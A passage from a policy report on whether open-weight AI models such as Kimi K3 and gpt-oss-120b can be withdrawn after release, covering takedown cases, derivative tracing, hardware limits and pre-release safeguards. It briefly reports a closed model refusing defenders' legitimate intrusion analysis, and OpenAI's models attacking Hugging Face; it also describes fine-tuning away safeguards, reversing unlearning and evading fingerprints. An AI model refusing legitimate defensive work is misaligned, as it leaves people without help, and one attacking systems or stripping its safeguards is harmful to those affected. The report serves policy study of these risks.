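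The phrase "already available worldwide" causes more difficulty. It describes every open-weight model from the day of its release, even one that could help someone make a pathogen, so on its own it would rule out any halt. A reply in Tech Policy Press made a similar argument, agreeing that a ban would be a terrible idea but denying that open models should escape rules on reducing risk. The signatories allowed for "proportionate safeguards", and a takedown after a real finding of catastrophic risk might count as one. They would presumably say that K3 was nowhere near that point, and the joint assessment supports that view for cyberattacks.

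Opponents of a ban also had a recent example of Chinese weights helping an American company. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff asked a leading closed model to help analyse the intrusion. It refused because its safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff then ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually have taken days. This is good evidence that defenders need a capable model they can run themselves, but weaker evidence that the model has to be Chinese. Axios did, however, describe powerful American alternatives in July as "limited at best". A closed developer could also give trusted defenders a version with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, but defenders under attack may not have time to apply for access.

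Both Just Security essays would base any restriction on testing, though in different ways. *Regulate, Don't Ban* would allow a model from any country onto the American market if it passed tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control. Officials could withdraw the model later if further testing exposed a flaw. China would have little basis to object in principle, since it screens all models before developers offer them to the Chinese public, though mainly for political content.

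*Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes that the government publish test results, turn them into voluntary standards, and then use ICTS rules to restrict models that fall short. It estimates that a well-equipped CAISI would cost $60 million a year. It also reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1, an earlier Chinese model, within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. Published evidence would help the government defend a restriction in court and persuade allies to adopt it too. The proposed standards would also cover a model's ideological alignment with a foreign adversary, which is separate from catastrophic risk. If officials combined the two, companies could reasonably suspect that a model judged unsafe had really been failed for political reasons.

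Conditional market access gives a regulator power over companies that sell in its market. Moonshot earns money from its hosted service and agreements with large providers, so it would have some reason to cooperate with American testers. A laboratory that gave its weights away and sold nothing in the United States would have almost no reason to. The testers could still download and examine its model, but only after publication, when a failed test could no longer keep the weights from spreading.

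Another objection to restrictions is that they drive people towards copies nobody supervises. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) urges the government to abandon export controls that miss their aims and look instead to the firms that provide access to models, which can watch for misuse and cut off customers. If the government forbade these firms to host K3, some customers might run it privately or send their data to Moonshot's own servers, where American officials would see even less. An earlier Just Security essay predicted that export controls on open models would be "porous and ineffective".

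No one knows how many customers would do this. Most businesses use a hosting provider because they don't want to run a model themselves, and K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs hardware that few private users could afford. If a provider dropped K3, these businesses would more likely switch to another hosted model. The people most determined to keep K3 would include those with something to hide, but they already have good reason to avoid a provider that could monitor them. The argument also depends on hosts supervising their customers, and Microsoft's disclaimer suggests that some do little to check the models they offer. Requiring American hosts to monitor K3 and report misuse would preserve more oversight than a ban, but it would leave the model easy to use.

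### What China might do

Beijing could have stopped K3's release but did not, so Webster infers that officials there saw no unacceptable risk in it, or in the releases of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4. Open releases have benefited China by putting its technology into products around the world, attracting investors and talent to young companies, and undercutting expensive American models. On July 17, the day after K3's launch, President Xi Jinping called for more "open source and openness" in AI. In the same speech, he asked for greater awareness of risk and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government has yet to decide how to balance these aims.

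Webster doubts that the Communist Party will restrict open weights out of fear that dissidents will use them, as many observers expect. His reason is that organising many people in China still means using platforms that verify identities and monitor posts. He finds it more plausible that a cyber threat to Chinese interests would lead to restrictions. Uren wrote in July that Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. He suspected that the steady supply of highly capable open-weight models was nearing its end.

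A Chinese restriction before release would work far better than any of the American proposals, because it could prevent the weights from being published. After release, Beijing could make Moonshot remove its official pages and could act against hosts in China, but it would have no more power than Washington over copies in other countries. Beijing would also follow its own interests, so it might not act against a model that threatened American hospitals but no Chinese ones.

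Other countries would also lose from a Chinese retreat. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, considers the consequences for "AI sovereignty". The term usually means a country's ability to run AI without depending on a foreign supplier. A government that has downloaded K3 can keep using it whatever Beijing or Washington decides, but it depends on Moonshot for a better successor, which either capital may be able to delay.

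### Slowing the next model

Uren wrote on July 24 that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List. By mid-October it had taken no such action over distillation, according to Zhou, and Reuters reported in November that officials had still not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies. As of early December, no designation of Moonshot is publicly known. In October the three most popular models on the OpenRouter service were all Chinese.

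The government instead acted on the computing power that Chinese laboratories need for training. Khawam had argued in September that export controls could reduce the risks of open-weight models, "but only at the right chokepoints", because developers lose control once the weights are public. Training is an obvious candidate because it requires thousands of advanced chips in places that officials can find. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the same rule that removed the control on weights, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres abroad that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

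The rule may considerably slow Chinese model development. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, sources told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Z.AI missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, and the rule could delay the model until 2027. But that month Z.AI also released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models three or four times its size. Laboratories that make such efficiency gains will need fewer of the chips that BIS can control.

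Limits on computing power delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones, because officials impose them before anyone knows what a model can do. The limits give defenders more time to prepare for K3's successors, but they don't stop anyone who downloaded K3 in July from running it.

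## Removing the app or the main download: DeepSeek, Llama and Stable Diffusion 1.5

Kimi K3's weights have stayed online, but governments and companies have acted against three earlier models, each time targeting a different means of access. In 2023 Meta asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove a tool for downloading its leaked Llama weights. In 2024 the American company Runway deleted its own copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, from Hugging Face. In 2025 Italy and South Korea acted against the chatbot app of the Chinese company DeepSeek. None of these actions followed a finding of catastrophic risk. Meta relied on copyright, the two governments acted over privacy, and Runway gave no public reason. The cases still show what happens to a model and its users when the best-known way of getting it disappears.

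### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on January 20, 2025 and offered the same model through a free app, which millions of people downloaded within days. On January 28, Italy's data protection authority asked what the company did with Italians' personal data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. On January 30, the authority ordered the two companies behind the chatbot to immediately limit their processing of Italian users' data, and opened an investigation. *Intelligenza artificiale* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2025) reports that the companies had replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them.

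Romano, writing for the Italian law site Diritti Comparati, says the authority's objections included DeepSeek storing the data in China and failing to appoint the EU representative that privacy law requires. These objections concern data people send to DeepSeek's servers. Someone who runs R1 on their own machine sends DeepSeek nothing, so the authority had no reason to extend its order to the weights.

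South Korea's privacy commission recommended that DeepSeek suspend its app while it changed its practices to comply with Korean law. DeepSeek agreed, and new downloads stopped on February 15. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website still worked. Downloads resumed on April 28. Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government devices, and in June Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content.

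The think tank CEPS counts investigations in 13 jurisdictions, but notes in *Why we have six months to regulate the AI that Europe isn’t building* (2026) that the weights remained free to download, including from Hugging Face. Other companies also sold access to R1. Microsoft added it to its cloud catalogue on January 29 and Amazon did the same on January 30, the day of the Italian order. R1's MIT licence let them do this without asking DeepSeek.

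An Italian business that lost the app could therefore get the same model from an American provider almost at once. This was arguably better for privacy, since the business's data no longer went to DeepSeek. But if the authority had feared that R1 could help someone make a weapon, removing the app would have failed, because the model was still available.

None of these measures was aimed at the weights, so CEPS reads too much into the episode when it treats it as proof that European enforcement cannot cope with a file that anyone can copy. The episode is better evidence of what can be done through app stores, because Apple and Google control how most people install phone apps and an app can disappear from a country within a day. CEPS wants the EU to place similar obligations on hubs, which it sees as the chokepoint for the weights.

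### Llama's leak and the 403 repositories

Meta announced LLaMA, the first of its Llama language models, in February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers it had approved, under a licence that barred commercial use. In early March, someone posted a torrent of the weights on the forum 4chan. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so a company has no central server to shut down. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta did not deny the leak and already seemed to be requesting takedowns.

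Copies soon appeared on sites that were easier to use. One Hugging Face repository, baffo32's *decapoda-research-llama-7B-hf* (2023), has a history that begins on March 5, two days after the leak. It contains the smallest version of the model, converted to work with Hugging Face's standard software.

In a notice dated March 20, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a repository containing a script that downloaded the weights from elsewhere. Meta alleged that all or most of the repository's forks (linked copies made by other users) also infringed its rights, and GitHub took down the whole network of 403 repositories. This mainly removed copies of the instructions for getting the weights. By then the torrent had been available for 17 days.

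The owner of llama-dl replied that the material did not qualify for copyright protection, and GitHub restored it. Meta appeared to have taken no further legal action when Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* was published about a year later. In June 2023, the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive to complain of the model's "unrestrained availability".

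Copies of the original Llama model are easy to find years later. One of them, jeffwan's *LLama 7B Hugging Face model*, had 11,946 downloads in one month in spring 2025. Its uploader had offered on the page to delete it if it broke any rules. The hosting provider Featherless lists baffo32's copy in its catalogue, under *baffo32/decapoda-research-llama-7B-hf* (2023).

These late copies do not show that a determined effort to remove them would have failed, because Meta had little reason to keep pursuing the old model after July 2023, when it published Llama 2, a better model, under a licence that allowed most commercial use. The first two weeks after the leak are better evidence. Meta wanted the weights back, knew about the leak almost immediately and had a legal claim to make, but others had already spread the file before its notice reached GitHub.

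### Who can make a hub take a model down

A publisher can delete its own repository whenever it likes. Anyone else has to persuade the hub or compel it.

Meta used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law that shields websites from liability for their users' copyright infringements if they remove material after a valid complaint. Under GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*, the copyright owner complains under penalty of perjury. If the complaint covers a whole repository, GitHub disables it promptly without deciding who is right. The user can file a counter-notice, as the owner of llama-dl did, and GitHub then restores the material unless the complainant shows within 10 to 14 days that it has gone to court.

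GitHub leaves forks online unless the complaint includes them. For networks of more than 100 repositories, it may accept a sworn statement that the complainant has reviewed a representative number of them. One notice from Meta removed 403 repositories this way. In 2024, GitHub removed 31,151 projects in response to about 2,000 valid notices, or roughly 15 per notice, according to TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 31,151 GitHub Projects Last Year*. Hugging Face has a similar procedure but gives the complainant 14 US business days to sue, according to ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process*.

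A safety regulator cannot use this route, because it is only for copyright complaints. A publisher willing to help the regulator could not do much with it either. OpenAI's licence for gpt-oss-120b, for example, lets everyone share the model, so a person who reposts it infringes nothing. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all, since a computer calculates them without a human author.

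GitHub has a separate procedure for governments. It asks a relevant official agency to send a request identifying the illegal content and the law or court order that makes it illegal. An official finding that a model is dangerous would therefore not be enough if no law in the agency's country prohibited publishing the model. GitHub tells the affected user, who can appeal, and posts the request publicly.

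Publishing these requests helps outsiders notice censorship. If a request concerned a dangerous model, publishing it would also show everyone which file the government wanted removed, and perhaps prompt people to save a copy. Hugging Face has the same problem, because reporting a repository there opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*.

One such discussion, *Legal issue(s)*, concerned Stable Diffusion 1.5, soon after Runway published it in October 2022. Stability AI, which had paid for the computing power, asked Hugging Face to remove the model, saying it was a leak of its intellectual property. A Hugging Face employee, julien-c, flagged the repository as disputed, said the company was waiting for a formal legal request, and invited both sides to comment in public. Runway's chief executive denied any breach, and Stability AI withdrew the request. By then the discussion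 had attracted many users, one of whom joked about downloading the model while reading the thread.

Hugging Face can also act without a legal demand. Its terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, let it remove content "at any time, at our sole discretion" if it has a concern. A government that shares convincing evidence with the hub might get a model removed within hours, while a contested court order could take weeks. However, voluntary removal requires the hub to agree with the government, and other hubs may not agree.

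When a government can cite a law, it may get a removal that applies only in its own country. GitHub uses the narrowest method it can, such as blocking internet addresses in that country. A company that rents servers abroad can get around such a block without disguising its location, because its software downloads the model to a foreign data centre and staff in the blocked country use it from there.

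### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the software that depended on it

In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that LAION-5B, a dataset used to train many image generators, contained hundreds of images of child sexual abuse. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on it, and offenders were using the model to make more such images. David Thiel of Stanford said that "legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download", according to PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos*. He accepted that the model would remain available on less legitimate sites.

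The following August, two AI safety experts asked Hugging Face why it still hosted the model, and then found that Runway's repository was gone. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) is their account. Hugging Face told them it had not removed the model and referred them to Runway, which did not answer. The timing suggests that their questions contributed to the removal, but Runway may have had other reasons.

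Stable Diffusion 1.5 had more than 6 million downloads from Hugging Face in the previous month, making it the site's most popular image generator. The number of people downloading it was certainly much smaller, because automated systems may fetch a model every time they start. The figure better indicates how many programs relied on that one download address.

Programs usually request a model from Hugging Face by its author and name, in this case "runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5". The first time a program runs, it downloads the files to a cache, a folder on the user's disk, and can load them from there afterwards. After the deletion, a program without a cached copy got a "404" (page not found) error. People who had used the model before could mostly keep using it. The deletion mainly affected new users and servers that start with an empty disk.

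The removal also affected some people who already had the weights. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running image generators, could load a model from a single file on the user's disk, but it looked up the model's settings in Runway's repository. If the user had not cached those settings, loading failed, even when the file was a derivative made by someone else. On August 30 the library's developers advised users to take the settings from the repository of DreamShaper, a popular derivative, and said they were working on a proper fix.

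Other repairs were just as simple once someone had found the problem. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a user called aki0327 wanted the model for Automatic1111, a popular program for running Stable Diffusion. The user thought the error was a licensing problem and asked Hugging Face for access, and another user replied with the address of a community copy. In *Change model repo id*, a Hugging Face employee, hysts, repaired an app by replacing Runway's name in its code with the name of the same copy. A month after the deletion, CaioXapelaum (2024) asked ByteDance in *Update SD1.5 code samples as runawayml/stable-diffusion-v-1-5 is deprecated* to correct sample code that still pointed to the missing page.

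These developers could repair their programs by changing one line because an identical model was available elsewhere. If every hub had removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 at once, they would have had to find a saved copy or adapt their programs to a different model. An effective halt would therefore disrupt developers much more than this deletion did.

### Mirrors and re-uploads

Stable Diffusion 1.5 never became unavailable. When Runway's page disappeared, the model-sharing site Civitai still offered the original and hundreds of derivatives, as IEEE Spectrum noted. Copies also appeared on Hugging Face itself, probably within days. The community copy that most people now use has almost the same address as the original, with "stable-diffusion-v1-5" in place of Runway's name. The hosting provider DeepInfra also kept the model in its catalogue, listed as *stable diffusion v1 5*.

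Runway had little ground to object to the copies, since the model's licence lets others redistribute it. Hugging Face was under no order to remove them and left them online. Deleting a repository does not affect a mirror, which is a separate set of files under someone else's account.

A hub that wanted to keep a model off its site could start by refusing any upload whose hash matched that of the banned file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and identical files always have the same one. This would catch Comfy-Org's re-upload, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, which its uploader describes as "hash-identical" to Runway's original. But the same page offers a second version that stores each weight with fewer digits. It works almost as well and has a different hash, so the filter would miss it. To recognise altered copies, the hub would need methods for tracing derivatives, which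 are less certain.

Removal can also create a security risk for anyone whose software still uses the old address. If an author deletes their entire Hugging Face account, anyone can register the name again and upload a different model at the same address. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, did this with abandoned names that Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogues still listed. When the cloud services deployed the replacement models, hidden code gave the researchers access to the machines running the models. Google now scans for such models every day.

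A regulator that made a publisher close its account could therefore expose the publisher's former users to an attack. The hub can prevent this by reserving the old name. It could also explain the removal in a notice at the old address, which would have made it less confusing for aki0327.

### Casual and determined users

No one appears to have measured how many people give up when a model disappears from its usual page. The closest evidence comes from Civitai, which announced a ban on models that imitate real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment processors. People had often used these models to make pornography of others without their consent. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, but the advance notice gave users time to organise, and hundreds joined a Discord channel to save the models and upload them elsewhere.

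A reporter later found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The uploaders had given them names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. But the archivists had also built a website where entering a model's old name, address or hash brought up a link to the copy.

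On these figures, about a tenth of the models had reappeared on the largest hub. That suggests removal reduced availability, though more copies may have existed on other sites or under names the reporter could not match. The archivists presumably saved the models they most wanted, and most of the 50,000 may have had few users to begin with. A model widely reported as a catastrophic danger would be among the first that people saved.

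The Civitai ban hindered casual users, who would not have found the model by searching only Hugging Face, but anyone who had heard of the archive could find it with one more search. Removing Stable Diffusion 1.5 hardly hindered anyone, because its replacement was on the same hub under nearly the same name. Bengio and colleagues expect takedowns to hinder casual wrongdoers, which is plausible, but these cases support that only where the hub also removes re-uploads or uploaders have to disguise them.

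These cases give little reason to think that removal stops determined people. Within two days of the Llama leak, somebody had obtained the weights, converted them and put them on a hub. Civitai's users wrote software to move models to Hugging Face in batches. A few such people can supply everyone else, so how the hub responds to their uploads matters more than whether it can discourage them.

Hubs would probably work harder to keep out a model that a government had found catastrophically dangerous than they did with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They would also have less time. Civitai's advance announcement gave its users a chance to copy models before they disappeared, and a public hearing over a halt order could do the same. An authority that wanted to limit copying would need to have the hubs suspend downloads before it announced its finding, then hear the publisher's objections afterwards. If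 the finding proved wrong, the hubs could restore the page, but that would not undo the harm to developers whose software had stopped working in the meantime.

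## Copies and modified versions: how far an order reaches beyond the original file

Even if every hub removed OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the same day, a regulator trying to stop existing copies and derivatives would still have to find out which other models contained the same weights and who had the hardware to run them.

### Downloads and copies

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 37.8 million downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face by May 23, 2026, less than ten months after its release. Its figures imply about 4.4 million downloads a month from February onwards.

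As with Stable Diffusion 1.5, far fewer people have the model than its download count suggests. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts every request for certain files, by default a small settings file, as a download, even when the request only asks for information about the file. Lambert and Brand add that automated software tests and bots inflate the totals.

Other copies never appear in the count. A company may download the model once and install it on a hundred servers, and people can get it from other sites. LM Studio's *gpt-oss-120b* page, for people who run models on their own computers, shows another 90,400 downloads. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a log of individual requests available to large publishers, which OpenAI could use to make a better estimate. But the log is anonymised, so a regulator could not use it to find out whom to contact.

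Casper and colleagues report more than three million downloads of the model a month. The table compares a steady rate of three million a month with the downloads Lambert and Brand recorded after the launch.

| Order issued after | Earlier downloads at a steady rate | Earlier downloads recorded |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 100,000 | About 61,000 (average day in the first week) |
| One week | 700,000 | 429,000 |
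| One month | 3 million | 2.7 million |
| Six months | 18 million | 21.5 million |

Someone who wants the model can download the file, which is about 65 gigabytes (GB), in about an hour and a half over a 100-megabit connection. If only one in a thousand of the first week's downloads produced a lasting copy, more than 400 copies would exist.

A late order could still hinder casual users. Only 7% of the downloads up to May 2026 took place in the first month, so an order issued after a month would have come before the other 93%. It would have stopped fewer than 93% of new users, because many of the later downloads went to machines that already had the model and some users would have found a mirror. Even so, most of the model's audience was still to come after the first month.

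### What people make from the weights

By about September 2025, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* page on Hugging Face listed 54 compressed versions, 62 fine-tuned ones, 21 adapters and 2 merges. More popular families have far more. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models in summer 2026, with about 180 to 210 new ones a day, according to Constellation Research. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were more than 300,000. The two presumably used different counting rules, and a regulator would need its own rule to say how many models an order covered.

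Derivatives can also spread faster than the original. A week after DeepSeek released R1, a Hugging Face user called fdaudens counted more than 550 new models made from the R1 family. They had 2.5 million downloads, against 540,000 for DeepSeek's own versions. Removing only DeepSeek's pages would have left online the models that accounted for about four-fifths of the combined downloads.

**Compressed versions** store each weight with fewer digits, so the model takes up less memory. An order naming gpt-oss-120b should cover these, since compression adds no new abilities. Mild compression keeps nearly all of a model's abilities. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) includes a more severe case, a model with 27 billion weights that someone had shrunk from 54 GB to 3.9 GB. A regulator would have to test whether a dangerous ability survived compression that severe.

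**Fine-tuned versions** of a model probably keep its dangerous abilities, because Casper and colleagues find that knowledge a model has learned is hard to remove. Even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken safeguards, so a version trained to answer customers' questions could be more dangerous than the original. People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. If an order names only the original, someone could argue that a fine-tuned version is a different model, so the order should expressly mention fine-tuned versions.

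Many people fine-tune a model by making an adapter, a small file of adjustments that software applies to the original weights. An adapter for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b contains none of the model's weights and does nothing without them. An order against gpt-oss-120b and everything containing its weights would therefore not cover an adapter that removes the safeguards, and anyone who had kept the original could still use the adapter with it.

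**Merged models** combine the weights of two or more parent models, usually by averaging them. The parents are normally fine-tuned versions of the same base model, so a merge of two gpt-oss-120b derivatives consists almost entirely of gpt-oss-120b and probably keeps its abilities. An order should cover the merged model for the same reason it covers the parents, but whoever made the merge may not know which model the parents were built from.

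**Models trained on another model's outputs** (distilled models) contain none of its weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of who builds on whose models, counts one model as a derivative of another only if it inherits weights, so shared architecture or code is not enough. An order naming the original would miss distilled models unless it also covered them. Whether they have the dangerous ability depends on what they were trained on, and a model trained on another's answers to algebra problems would learn little about pathogens.

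DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-32B falls into two of these categories because DeepSeek made it by training a Qwen model on R1's outputs. It has been downloaded 24.7 million times, nearly as often as R1 itself (24.8 million). An order against the Qwen model would cover it as a fine-tuned version, but an order against R1 would need a clause on outputs to cover it. The clause in the July text of the FRONTIER Act applies only to models developed after the order.

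A regulator could presume that any model containing the original's weights is dangerous, and let that model's maker rebut this with tests. That would spare some harmless products without making officials test every derivative first. But a fine-tuned version may pass a test only because the dangerous ability is hidden, and someone else might bring it back with a little more training. Makers would have to try to restore the ability before testing their models, which a small company may not know how to do.

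### Recognising a derivative

The easiest way to trace a model is to read what its uploader wrote. Hugging Face provides a field for naming the parent model, but uploaders can leave it blank and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that more than 60% of models on the site document no parent. The free-text description helps somewhat. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) reports that a simple program that picked the first model name in each description found the right parent in about 54% of 2,055 test cases. Someone trying to evade an order would leave the parent out or name a false one.

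File hashes match only exact copies, so they would miss the version of gpt-oss-120b that a user called 66ton99 converted to a format for Apple computers.

Comparing the weights works much better. The modelDNA tool samples weights from the same positions in two models and scores how closely they match, where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 means no relation. A compressed copy of Mistral 7B, a small model, scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool reads only a few hundred megabytes and takes about two minutes for a model of that size. At that speed, 100 ordinary computers could check all 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face in about 40 days, though larger models would take longer.

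It can also work out what went into a merge. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the numbers sampled from two parents and *y* is the number at the same position in the merged model, then

*y* ≈ *αx*₁ + (1 − *α*)*x*₂,

where *α* is the first parent's share. The tool looks for the share that best fits hundreds of thousands of positions at once. For one merge whose maker had published the recipe, it came within 0.011 of the true shares. It needs to have the likely parents on file, and it rejects merges that change the number of layers.

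Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 real models, comparing each with eight possible parents. It found the right parent in all 13 cases that had one and wrongly matched none of the 107 unrelated pairs. These results are good, but the test was small enough that they are also statistically compatible with a false-match rate of nearly 3% and a detection rate of only about 80%. On a site with 2.9 million repositories, a false-match rate of just 0.1% would wrongly flag 2,900 of them, so a hub should not delete models on this evidence without a human check.

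None of this works if the regulator cannot get the weights. A hosting provider, for example, may sell access to a model under its own brand and refuse to say which model it is. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes a way to identify such models from their answers to multiple-choice questions. It uses questions on which the original gives a wrong answer that unrelated models rarely give, because two models that share many unusual mistakes probably share an ancestor. In one example, a fine-tuned Qwen model gave the same answer as its parent to 39 of 40 questions, while a separately trained Qwen model agreed with that parent on only 10.

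The researchers tested the method on 770 pairs of models, in which the suspected copies included fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled versions. It caught 87.8% of the related pairs when set to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated ones. That is accurate enough to justify an investigation, but not to prove that a particular service uses a banned model. If a regulator checked 10,000 online services, of which 100 secretly used a banned model, it would correctly flag about 88 and wrongly flag about 99, so more than half of the flagged services would be innocent. The regulator could then demand the weights from those 187 services and compare them directly with the banned model's.

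Distilled models are the hardest to recognise from their weights, because they never contained the original model's weights. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) confirms that the usual comparisons work poorly on them. It gets better results by checking whether the suspect model resembles the supposed teacher more than it resembles other models. Even a strong resemblance may be disputed, since two developers can train on similar public data.

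Deliberate evasion is a problem for every method. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that researchers have defeated fingerprints once thought robust, and Zhang and colleagues assume that nobody is altering a model's answers to escape the test. The published error rates therefore apply mainly to people who are not hiding anything. These methods would be most useful for finding businesses that had used a derivative without knowing its origin. Even an undisguised copy can escape detection on a private computer that the public can't access, because nobody can test it.

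A company may also contest the result. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and those of a Qwen model, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen, and no neutral body was able to repeat the analysis. To enforce an order against derivatives, a regulator would need a trusted laboratory and published thresholds before such a dispute arose.

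### How a model's size affects enforcement

To run a model at reasonable speed, a computer has to hold its weights in memory. OpenAI stores gpt-oss-120b at about half a byte per parameter. At half a byte each, the weights need half a gigabyte of memory for every billion parameters.

| Parameters | Memory for the weights | Hardware that can hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 10 GB | A laptop with 16 GB of memory |
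| 120 billion | 60 GB | One 80 GB data-centre chip, or an expensive laptop with 128 GB |
| 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Eighteen 80 GB chips, or three servers with eight chips each |

These are minimum figures, because the model also needs some memory to work in. They agree with OpenAI's own figures, which are 16 GB for its 20-billion-parameter model and a single 80 GB chip for gpt-oss-120b. The last row is for a model the size of Kimi K3, all of which could fit on one server with eight of Nvidia's newer 288 GB chips.

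Regulators can do almost nothing to control the 20-billion-parameter model through cloud companies, because anyone with a decent laptop can run it at home. OpenAI says it can also be fine-tuned on consumer hardware. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio have moved this kind of use out of the cloud, where cloud companies could monitor it. According to Lambert and Brand, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of downloads of the open models they track.

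How far an order against gpt-oss-120b would reach depends on who is using the model. Microsoft offers it as a managed service (*gpt-oss-120B*), and OpenRouter passes requests for it to several competing hosts (*gpt-oss-120b*). An order to these companies would cut off many ordinary customers, but it would do little to stop a small group that owned one suitable chip or rented one for an afternoon. Such a rental would be hard to spot because a cloud company sees thousands of similar ones and normally can't see which model a customer has loaded.

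Cloud companies would be much more useful against a dangerous model the size of K3, because most private users would have to rent the hardware from a business that has their payment details. Fine-tuning K3 would take even more hardware than using it. Legitimate companies also commonly rent 18 or more chips, so the provider would have to ask large customers what they were running and perhaps check. But a foreign government or a large company could run K3 in its own data centre.

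This advantage shrinks with time. Gomes cites an estimate that hardware costs fall by about 30% a year. At that rate, equipment that costs $500,000 today would cost about $84,000 in five years. Compression could shrink the advantage sooner. If someone could compress K3 as much as the 27-billion-parameter model that was reduced to 3.9 GB, its weights would take up about 400 GB, and those of gpt-oss-120b about 17 GB. Both models would lose some quality, perhaps enough to remove the danger. A regulator relying on size to limit access should therefore test compressed versions and track the cost of running them.

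### Measures built in before release

Developers and researchers have looked for ways to make a model safer, or easier to stop, before they publish it.

**Staged release** can include a split deployment between access for trusted testers, as with GLM-5.3, and full publication. Users run part of the model on their own machines and the developer runs the rest, so the developer can halt the model at any time by switching off its part. However, Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small missing portions, at least in the small models researchers have tested. Nobody knows how much of a leading model a developer would have to keep back to prevent this. Sending data back and forth also slows the model down. The developer can no longer halt the model once it publishes the missing part.

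Filtering the training data removes dangerous material before the model can learn from it. It has the best evidence behind it of any measure developers can use today. Casper and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by O'Brien and colleagues in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats, and the reduction lasted through thousands of steps of further training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

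Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI researchers tried a form of filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. O'Brien's filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats if someone gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. For cyberattacks, it may be impossible to remove the dangerous knowledge without also removing what defenders need. Filtering can reduce the need for a halt, but it does not provide a way to carry one out.

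**Tamper resistance** aims to stop people from restoring an ability that the developer has trained the model to suppress or forget. Developers of these methods often report that the methods withstand thousands of training examples. Casper and colleagues found that the best ones lasted only several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked them. In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite research that reversed such "unlearning" with fewer than 100 examples. They judge filtering to be more robust and call technical protections for open-weight models immature overall. Stronger tamper resistance would make misuse harder, but a regulator could not add it to copies people already have.

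Of these measures, only **expiring or hardware-bound weights** are designed to let someone stop a copy after its release. An expiry date in an ordinary model file would not work, because users can change the software that is supposed to enforce it. The chip itself would have to block the model from running without a valid permit. The developer could then issue one-month permits and stop renewing them after a halt order.

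Gomes favours building this kind of check into chips, so that governments can allow wide distribution of weights and still verify how people use them. He accepts that there are obstacles, including older chips without the feature, the difficulty of checking so many machines, and civil liberties concerns. Casper and colleagues doubt that smaller developers could afford the specialised hardware and expect locking to suit only niche uses. The weights would also have to stay encrypted everywhere outside the approved chips, since a single readable copy would run on any older machine. No developer is known to have released a leading model this way, and no such lock restricts the copies of gpt-oss-120b or K3 that people have already downloaded.

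## Court rulings on banning published code: encryption, DVD copying and printable guns

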